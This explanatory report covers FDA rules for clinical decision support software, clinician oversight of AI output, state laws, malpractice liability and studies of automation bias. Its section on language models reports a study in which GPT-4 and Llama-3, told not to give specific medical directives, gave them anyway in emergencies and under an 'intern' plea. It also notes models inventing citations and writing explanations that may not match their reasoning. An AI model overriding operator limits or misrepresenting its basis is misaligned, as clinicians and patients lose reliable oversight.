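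Automation bias supports the same argument. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It says the bias increases when clinicians have little time to consider other information. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the agency cites only one paper for this, a 2004 article from an aeronautics conference. That is weak support for a rule about medicine, although researchers have also studied the bias in experiments with clinicians.

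The FDA now warns software makers against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 disclosure demands were "virtually impossible to meet" and welcome the change, partly because it lets companies keep more of their technology secret. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation than a long one, but a short one may omit details showing that the software doesn't suit the patient. The FDA therefore suggests making further detail available to those who want it.

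### Devices that the FDA chooses not to regulate

Under the new policy, a program that gives a single recommendation is still a device, but one under enforcement discretion. That status is easy to confuse with non-device CDS. Cooley describes single-recommendation software as potentially non-device CDS, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) says that the FDA's examples could satisfy criterion 3. FDA officials contradicted both readings at a March 2026 industry town hall. According to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), such software fails criterion 3, but the agency does not intend to enforce the law against it.

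The FDA reviews neither kind of software before sale, so the result for patients is the same today. But enforcement discretion gives makers less security than non-device status. The FDA created the policy without asking for public comment and could withdraw it by revising the guidance again. To regulate software that meets all four criteria, it would need the formal finding of likely serious harm or a new law from Congress. Non-device status isn't completely secure either, because the FDA can change how it interprets the criteria, as many developers thought it did in 2022.

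The FDA's cardiovascular example shows how small changes move a product across the boundary. The software predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain.

These inputs pass criterion 1 because they are individual results, not images or continuous signals. They pass criterion 2 because doctors understand and accept their relevance. The software fails criterion 3 because a risk score is a single specific output. If it also explains its basis well enough to meet criterion 4, and a single score is clinically appropriate, it falls under enforcement discretion. The FDA then changes one feature at a time:

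| Version | Criteria it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future events from the ordinary clinical data | 3 | Enforcement discretion |
| Uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours | 3 and 4 | Device under FDA oversight |
| Adds genomic variants with no established relevance | 1, 2 and 3 | Device under FDA oversight |

The last two versions therefore need FDA review. In the 24-hour version, the doctor may have to act before there is time to check the reasoning. The version that uses genomic variants fails criterion 1, because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns, and criterion 2, because evidence of the variants' relevance is missing. Software can still use some genetic information without counting as a device. For example, a doctor can enter the result of an FDA-authorized test for a lung cancer mutation, and the software can list the approved drugs that match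 it.

The FDA has not said how far off an event must be to count as "future". One example in its guidance of software under enforcement discretion is a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The guidance treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, but gives no time frame for the prediction. At the town hall, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that predictions of harm within 24 hours do not always fail criterion 4. A company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next two weeks would have to ask the agency or risk guessing wrong.

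The time limit is also an imperfect guide to how much harm an error could cause. A long-term risk score that is too low could lead a doctor to withhold preventive drugs for years. The doctor has more time to question that score than to question a 24-hour warning, but may have no particular reason to do so.

### Can a clinician check a language model's answer?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can use a patient's record to answer almost any medical question in fluent prose. Whether such a product can be non-device CDS depends mostly on criterion 4. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not address how AI products could meet the criteria. Asked about LLMs at the town hall, Deoras said that they may meet criterion 4 if they sufficiently enable a professional to review the basis for a recommendation. This answer restates the criterion but does not explain how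 a developer could satisfy it.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 paper on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that generative models fail the test. A language model produces text by repeatedly calculating which word fragment is likely to come next, and a doctor can't inspect those calculations as a chain of medical reasoning. The model can write an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. A model may also invent a study or cite a real one that doesn't support the claim, and a doctor would discover the mismatch only by reading the study.

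This is persuasive if "basis" means the model's internal process, but less so if it means the evidence for the recommendation. Suppose a model recommends a drug, quotes the relevant guideline with a link to the original, and lists the kidney function and allergies it took from the patient's record. A doctor can check each of these without knowing how the model calculated its answer, just as they can check a colleague's suggestion without knowing how the colleague thought of it.

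The FDA's guidance supports both readings. The agency asks for identifiable sources and patient data, which a well-designed product could supply, but it also says a clinician should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails criterion 4 partly because it doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation. A language model could list such variables, but the list might not be accurate. Even under the more generous reading, the doctor has to open the sources, and software that saves time by summarizing them gives the doctor a reason not to open them.

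Language models also have trouble staying within an informational role. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorization and therefore must not give specific directives or replace a professional's judgment, especially in time-critical situations. In each of five scenarios, they asked about preventive care and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times per model.

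Every final answer on preventive care stayed within the rules. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like output, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment, in all 25 responses, and Llama-3 did so in 52%. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance to the instructions did not change these overall rates. The team also tried a plea from a user who claimed to be an intern who didn't know what to do. With the basic instructions, GPT-4 gave device-like output in response to 80% of these pleas and Llama-3 to 36%. In most cases the plea was unnecessary because the models had already given device-like output when asked directly.

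The percentages do not describe current products. Both models are several generations old, and the experiment used general chatbots with written instructions, while a company building a medical product could add filters or restrict the topics. The 2026 guidance relaxes the treatment of single recommendations, but the emergency answers still fail criterion 4 because they give time-critical advice.

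Breaking the rules was not always bad for the patient. For the opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. Refusing to name a treatment would have followed the rules more closely but helped the patient less. However, Weissman and colleagues' own table lists Llama-3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an overdose, and aspirin treats neither. Their judgment that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate is therefore hard to accept in full.

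The FDA regulates products by intended use, but the same language model can summarize a guideline in one answer and direct emergency treatment in the next. Weissman and colleagues conclude that developers need better ways to keep a model's output within its authorized purpose, and that regulators may need a way to authorize decision support that is not tied to one condition.

### Advice to patients

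The exclusion covers only software for health care professionals, so an app that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient can't qualify. The FDA says that software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. This fits the logic of criterion 4, because an oncologist can compare a recommended drug with the underlying studies, but most patients lack the training to do so. Many patients also use the software because no professional is available.

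Some patient apps that count as devices don't go through review, because the FDA already exercises enforcement discretion for some low-risk apps. Before 2022 the agency proposed a similar policy for certain decision support for patients, but Covington reports that neither final version of the guidance included it. Makers of symptom checkers and health chatbots therefore have little specific guidance on which of their products the FDA will pursue.

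Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should pursue ChatGPT Health, the health service of OpenAI's chatbot. They consider it an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. Chatbot makers commonly state that their products are not for medical advice, and Weissman and colleagues give these disclaimers as the reason the FDA does not regulate most language models. But a disclaimer alone can't determine intended use, which also depends on design and marketing. It becomes weaker evidence as a service does more to invite people to describe symptoms and upload records.

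Software for patients can also avoid device regulation under the Cures Act's separate exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a pre-market submission, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA widened this route in January 2026, on the same day it revised the CDS guidance. Six months earlier, it had warned the company WHOOP that a wearable feature for estimating blood pressure was a device. The new wellness guidance allows such estimates if the maker intends them only for wellness and meets other conditions. The product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it is not allowed to tell them the reading is abnormal. They expect this to confuse people. Limiting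 software to information can also make the information worse. A user with dangerously high blood pressure would get a vaguer message because the maker wants to avoid a medical claim.

### The dispute over the boundary

The 2022 guidance led to a long argument over whether the FDA was regulating software that Congress had told it to leave alone. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group, petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, and MedTech Dive reports that the group accused the FDA of "imposing arbitrary rules on technology development". Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician and then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, made a similar case in an April 2024 letter to the FDA commissioner (Senate HELP Committee, 2024).

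Cassidy argued that Congress had exempted decision support that supplements a provider's care without directing it, and that the FDA had ignored this instruction. He objected that the agency had expanded its authority through guidance instead of formal rulemaking, without identifying a specific safety problem to justify it. He also worried that small medical practices that build their own tools could suddenly be regulated as device makers.

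Cassidy's argument is strongest on the statute's text, which does not mention risk scores or urgency and does not expressly require a list of options. Covington explains that the FDA seemed to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations" to exclude software that gives only one, which is weak support for the exclusion. Cassidy was less convincing in suggesting that the FDA first had to show that the tools were likely to cause serious harm. The law requires that finding before the FDA can regulate software that meets the four criteria, but the FDA's position was that the disputed software did not meet them.

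Cassidy also asked what evidence the FDA had on automation bias, including any reports of harm to patients. The question was fair, but a lack of reports would not prove much, because the FDA's reporting system captures AI errors poorly.

*FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, a commentary by the insurer Medmarc, reports that the FDA reaffirmed its interpretation in December 2024 despite two petitions. In its 2026 revision, the agency gave critics much of what they wanted in practice but did not concede the legal point. Opponents of the looser policy can now make the procedural complaint. Arnold & Porter observe that the FDA again made its changes without prior public comment, and that these opponents might challenge the policy in court.

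Those opponents would have a reasonable concern about safety. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, still warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Under the 2022 guidance, the maker of a cardiovascular risk score would have had to deal with the FDA before selling it. Now the maker can decide for itself that the score qualifies for enforcement discretion and start selling it.

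Even a careful clinician's review is a poor substitute for validation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a risk score gives a patient a 6% chance of a heart attack, when similar patients actually have a 12% chance. The doctor prescribes a preventive drug only above 10%, so this patient doesn't get it. The doctor checks the patient's weight, smoking history and test results, and all are correct. The published study behind the score also looks sound. The doctor can't tell from this patient's record that the score is half of what it should be, because finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes for many patients. The first Epic sepsis model had been in use for years before outside researchers published such a comparison.

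Disclosure can help here if it shows, for instance, that the maker validated the score on a very different population. But a hospital that wants to know how well the score works on its own patients has to test it on them or find someone who has.

The boundary can also influence how companies design products. A developer might leave out a heart recording that would improve a prediction, because analyzing it would make the software a device. The product would be easier to sell but might be less accurate. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has warned that device regulation could also keep useful AI tools out of electronic patient records, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A later RAPS report, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, describes his proposal that Congress create separate rules for AI models that academic medical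 centers develop and use themselves. These models would then be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

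## Keeping a clinician in control of the decision

Software that only informs a clinician still depends on that clinician to notice when it is wrong. Clinician oversight means that a clinician reviews the output and can reject it or stop the action. Companies often call this keeping a "human in the loop", a vague phrase that covers both a radiologist who reads every mammogram before looking at the software's marks and a doctor who checks a few dozen automated prescriptions a week after patients started taking the drugs.

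### Forms of oversight

| Form | What the clinician sees, and when | What the clinician can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reading | The scan or record alone, before the software's output | Everything, because nobody has acted |
| Approval before action | The output, often with some of the data behind it, before anyone acts | Everything, because nobody has acted |
| Review soon after action | The output and the action, minutes to days later | Only steps that are reversible or have not reached the patient |
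| Review of a sample | A fraction of past cases, often much later | Usually little for those patients, though the maker can fix the software for later ones |
| Escalation | Only the cases that the software passes on | Everything in those cases, nothing in the others |

With independent reading, a radiologist might record a finding before opening the software's result. The software can't have influenced that finding, and any disagreement is visible. But the radiologist saves no time, and the clinic needs a rule for settling disagreements. Approval before action is quicker because the clinician starts from the software's answer, such as a drafted treatment plan, and decides whether to sign it, but this also makes automation bias more likely.

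Letting a clinician review a decision after the software has acted on it works only if the clinician can catch an error before it harms the patient. If software wrongly renews a blood pressure drug, a doctor who notices the same afternoon can call the pharmacy before the patient collects it. But if software starts a clot-dissolving drug in a patient whose stroke was caused by bleeding, a review an hour later may be too late to prevent the damage.

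Checking a random sample of outputs is more useful for measuring software than for protecting individual patients. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 automated renewals are wrong and a doctor checks a random 5% of them. The doctor will see about five of the errors, and the other 95 or so will go unnoticed. A small sample can also give a misleading measurement. If a share p of outputs is wrong, a reviewer who recognizes every error has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one in n random cases. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 cases and 95% for 300.

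Escalation saves the most time, but it depends on the software to identify the cases it can't handle. Errors are most likely to escape review when the output looks confident. The mammography product in the Swiss study gave low scores to many cancers on images from Philips machines. A clinic that sent only high-scoring images to a radiologist would have missed those cancers.

A product can combine these forms or move from one to another. Utah's pilot program for prescription renewals, for example, loosens physician review in stages.

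### What a clinician needs in order to refuse

To control a decision, a clinician needs relevant information, enough time, the competence to judge the software's output, and the authority to reject it without penalty. A clinician who lacks any of these can be present at every decision without controlling it.

Information is often the weakest of these. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an example from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group. Software recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. Legal and medical experts also worry about software misjudging how urgent a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge, which leaves the patient waiting longer and the doctor with no recommendation to reject.

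The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls for makers to disclose enough information for physicians to make sound clinical decisions. This information may include the sources of the evidence and a grade for its strength. The AMA's *AI tool evaluation guide* teaches physicians to read model cards, which are standardized summaries of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limitations. A model card can show that a tool performs badly on a certain kind of patient, but physicians also need to see the inputs for the patient in question, because the card can't show that today's output used last year's diagnosis.

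A hospital can easily promise doctors time to review the software's outputs and later cut it. A doctor who has to approve 100 outputs in an hour has 36 seconds for each, including the time to open the record. A hospital that bought the software to save labor has a reason to keep reviews short.

The clinician has to be competent at the particular task. A family doctor could countersign a LumineticsCore result, but the signature would add no protection if the doctor could not read retinal photographs. The surgeons in the TruDi reports had the competence and the authority but, if the allegations are right, they did not have accurate information.

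Clinicians can lose authority over a decision even if no one formally takes it away. If a hospital requires a written justification for rejecting the software's recommendation but not for accepting it, accepting becomes the easy choice. A doctor may also fear that a rejection will look bad in court, and the evidence on jurors below suggests that this fear is reasonable.

Industry groups want regulators to give makers credit for oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer", along with clinical urgency, when it rates the consequences of a wrong output. This is partly sensible, since a qualified reviewer can stop an error. But one with 36 seconds and no access to the inputs would also count in the maker's favor unless the FDA asked about working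 conditions. The hospital mostly sets those conditions, and the maker may not know them.

### When review reduces errors

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong decision. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that the software errs with probability e, that clinicians correct a fraction c of its errors, and that they wrongly overturn a fraction o of its correct outputs. Then:

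Final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first term is the software's errors that the clinician does not correct, and the second is the new errors that the clinician adds. The table applies the formula to 10,000 outputs with e = 5% and o = 1%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of errors corrected (c) | Software errors that remain | Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Final error rate |
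|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 5.00% |
| 60% | 200 | 95 | 2.95% |
| 20% | 400 | 95 | 4.95% |

If reviewers correct 60% of errors, review reduces the total number of errors by about two fifths. If they correct 20%, they fix 100 errors but introduce 95, so the clinic pays for 10,000 reviews and ends up with five fewer errors.

Review lowers the error rate only if c is greater than o(1 − e)/e, which is 19% in this example. This threshold rises steeply as the software improves. If the software errs only 1% of the time and o stays at 1%, clinicians have to correct more than 99% of its errors to lower the error rate. Reviewers who correct 60% of errors would lower the error rate in the first example, but with this more accurate software they would raise it from 1% to 1.39%.

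The effect of oversight also depends on how many outputs clinicians review. If they review a random 5% of outputs before anyone acts on them, and correct 60% of the errors in that sample, the overall error rate falls only from 5% to 4.9%.

The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that a correction always produces the right answer, and that overturning a correct output always produces a wrong one. It also treats c and o as fixed, but reviewers may become less alert when errors are rare, and some errors are much easier to see than others. Experiments have measured how often clinicians catch errors, and a hospital should consult that evidence rather than guess at c.

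The most important assumption is that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the 100 errors corrected at c = 20% were missed cancers, and the 95 added errors each led to one unnecessary follow-up scan. The error rate would hardly change, but the patients would be much better off. A hospital deciding whether review is worthwhile should therefore count missed diseases and false alarms separately.

### State laws that require a clinician's judgment

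The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 1, 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. They must act within the scope of their license, use AI only in ways that no other law prohibits, and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The provision remains in the 2026 Texas Health and Safety Code, under the title *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record*.

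The Texas Legislature first considered a stricter bill, which would have required practitioners to review all information from the AI "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. The final law sets no deadline for the review and relies on the Medical Board's standards for its quality. Because the duty concerns records, it is also less clear what the law requires when a doctor reads a risk score on a screen and never saves it.

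The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. After three violations, the relevant agency can suspend or revoke a license. These penalties apply to practitioners and other organizations that handle patient records, but the section on AI places the duty to review on the practitioner alone.

A second Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026. According to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, providers must tell patients about AI in their treatment by the date of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Disclosure lets patients ask whether the doctor checked the software, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks it.

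Illinois restricts the software's role more directly, though only in mental health care. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. They may use an AI-drafted treatment plan only if they review and approve it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

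The Illinois approach is easier to enforce in extreme cases, because an investigator can establish whether a chatbot was conducting therapy, but proving whether a therapist thought about a drafted treatment plan before signing it is much harder. Neither the Texas provision nor the Illinois act sets a minimum review time or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors, so a clinic could comply with either one even if its reviewers almost never made corrections.

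### Who is liable when the software or the clinician is wrong

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor did less than a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and that this caused the injury. A doctor who accepts a wrong output is therefore at risk if a careful colleague would have questioned it. Relying on the software is not a complete defense, because the decision was the doctor's. If the doctor rejects a wrong output and treats the patient correctly, there is usually no injury and no case. The situation is difficult when a doctor rejects an output that turns out to be right.

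Courts have little experience with malpractice cases involving AI. Lauren DeMoss, a health care lawyer quoted in Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, says that "it remains to be seen" how AI will affect malpractice liability. Researchers have tried to predict the effect using mock jurors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The two groups of participants had 652 and 682 people, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Some participants read a version without AI. In other versions, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too.

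Participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found what the radiologist missed than if there was no AI. If the AI had also missed it, they were no more likely to side with the radiologist than in the version without AI, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

This gives radiologists a reason to follow an alarm they believe is false, since dismissing it might lead to a large lawsuit and an unnecessary scan probably won't. If many radiologists reason this way, they will correct fewer of the software's false alarms, and c will fall even if their skill and attention stay the same.

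Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. The researchers gave some of them the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's flags that are false, and the false omission rate, the share of patients marked normal who have the disease. In the invented example of 1,000 mammograms, the false discovery rate was 92%. A juror who knows that can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag. A hospital that never measured these rates could not show them to a jury.

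Whether a clinician reads a scan before seeing the AI's result can also affect jurors. In a 2026 experiment, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, 2026). Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. One group was told that the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and the other that the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

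The missed bleed and the injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how carefully the radiologist seemed to have worked. A hospital could reasonably adopt independent reading for legal protection, but the experiment does not show that double reading catches more bleeds. Both experiments also used short hypothetical cases about radiologists, whereas in a real trial expert witnesses would argue for days about what a careful doctor should have done.

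Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care could come to include AI, and that a doctor might then face a claim for not using it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues against judging doctors by the software's average performance alone. Software that does better overall can still systematically harm a minority group, and a doctor may be right to depart from its output for a patient in that group. Berz would keep the clinician legally accountable but base responsibility on whether the institution validated the software and whether its output could be explained.

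### Suing the developer

An injured patient can also sue the company that made the software. A wrongful-death case from Alabama shows that a contract leaving judgment to doctors can protect the company, and that the company's advertising can weaken that protection. The software scored test results against fixed protocols, and the court did not describe it as AI, but it divided the work with doctors in the same way as much AI/ML medical software does.

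In 2015, 29-year-old Joshua Sampson went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software produced a report that labeled his heart ultrasound "normal". A nurse practitioner went over the report with him and, by his mother's account, told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of an arrhythmia caused by a different congenital heart condition.

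HeartWise argued that it offered a screening program, not a diagnostic one, and that the clinic's staff had "full discretion" over treatment. Its representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before HeartWise sent the report to the clinic, because HeartWise did not practice medicine. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report and read the electrocardiogram himself. A physician was nominally in control, but the doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film behind the "normal" result before Sampson died.

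In 2023 the court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise, the developer, for several reasons. But it revived a fraud claim, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its program. A company brochure had promised that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court ruled only that the fraud claim could go forward, not that HeartWise had committed fraud. Bettelheim writes that HeartWise escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final decisions to doctors, which describes only part of the outcome.

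Patients face further obstacles when they sue over AI. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says they may be unable to get information about how a product works. They may also struggle to propose a reasonable alternative design or to prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. The clinician is often easier to sue, even when the software caused the error.

### Who should answer for the software's performance

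Doctors and hospitals object to this division of responsibility. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), Vaidya reports that provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue mainly that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Hospitals add that many systems are "black boxes," which makes their flaws hard to find from outside.

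An AMA framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the software. As Vaidya (2026) summarizes the argument in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, physicians should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a product to be responsible for the resulting harm.

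Developers have reasons for leaving responsibility with the user. They don't examine the patient, and they can't stop a doctor from using a product on people it was not designed for. Hospitals also make choices that affect performance, such as the score at which Epic's sepsis model sends an alert. AdvaMed holds that today's products mostly inform clinicians who make the decisions, which implies that the clinician should catch a bad output.

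That last argument is convincing for errors that show up in an individual patient's record. If software recommends penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy, the doctor is well placed to notice. The argument is much weaker for errors that appear only across many patients, such as a risk score that is consistently too low, because the developer or the hospital has to look for those. The provider groups are right on this point. But Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed also wants the FDA to avoid post-market monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. If makers do less monitoring and doctors can't see the pattern, nobody will be looking for some errors.

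For now, private contracts settle much of this. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's analysis, notes that AI vendors may resist broad promises of this kind. The AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Large hospital systems may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small practice probably has to accept what the vendor offers.

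The FDA could require makers to do more testing and monitoring, but it does not decide malpractice cases. Even if it gave the provider groups everything they asked for, state courts and legislatures would still largely determine who pays an injured patient. The agency also has no authority over software that falls outside the definition of a device.

The AMA's proposed shield would give doctors one less reason to check the software's output, because they couldn't be sued for accepting a wrong one. Its supporters have an interest in playing down that drawback. And if patients can't sue the doctor and can't prove a case against the developer, they may get no compensation. Mandatory insurance would ensure that the company could pay, but the patient would still have to prove fault. Berz identifies one way around that problem, in which courts draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep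 or disclose information within its control. A developer that kept no record of what its software showed the doctor could then lose on that point.

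## How often clinicians catch the software's mistakes

Some researchers measure how many of the software's mistakes clinicians correct by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice. Others use the software's unaltered output and compare doctors' answers before and after they see it. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of patients whose diagnosis the researchers already know. This makes the answers easy to score, but the doctors have no other patients waiting and can't harm anyone by being careless.

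### Deliberately wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

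Physicians who saw only unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The graders did not know which group a physician was in. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Both groups saw unaltered recommendations in the other three cases. If the whole gap in accuracy came from the three cases with flawed advice, accuracy in those cases was almost 29 percentage points lower in the second group.

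The physicians did not have to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Errors in half of the cases may also have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work, where errors are rarer.

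*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment in which 223 health professionals completed a simulated diagnostic task. Correct AI support made them much more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy below the baseline. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but biased answers removed much of the benefit. Specialists gained nothing from the lists.

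Older experiments with image-reading software found the same problem. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The FDA has also found that radiologists cannot readily detect errors by computer-aided detection software. But Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats simulated reading experiments like the mammogram study as signals that need further testing, not as proof of what happens in clinics.

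In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested biased models, meaning models that made systematic errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations of the model's output did not eliminate the effect.

In later studies, wrong advice also made doctors less accurate, but the size of the effect varied widely. The 60-point drop among Dratsch's least experienced radiologists is about twice the largest drop that the Pakistani trial's averages suggest. The studies differed in their tasks, errors and doctors, so no single figure describes how often clinicians catch mistakes.

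### Mistakes the software makes by itself

Experiments with inserted errors show that software can mislead doctors, but not whether it does them more good than harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

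Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The other counts that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to work out where the gains and losses came from:

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
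| **Total** | **736** | **608** |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. In all 31, the physician had the right answer before seeing CORA's. When the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no physician found the right answer by examining CORA's sources.

The sources also made physicians more likely to accept some of CORA's errors. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

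This is a problem for the fourth criterion for non-device CDS, which relies on professionals being able to review the basis for a recommendation. These physicians reviewed that basis source by source, with the relevant sentences highlighted. This helped when they noticed that support was missing, but a source on the right topic often wrongly reassured them.

The figures on wrong answers are imprecise because only 48 decisions tested whether a physician would give up a right answer for a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally, so something else about the questions could explain part of the difference. Some physicians might also have corrected their answers on a second look without CORA.

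Two other trials had more encouraging results. In the randomized trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of a language model's responses. The cardiologists usually spotted them, and their assessments with the model contained fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% relies on the cardiologists' reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

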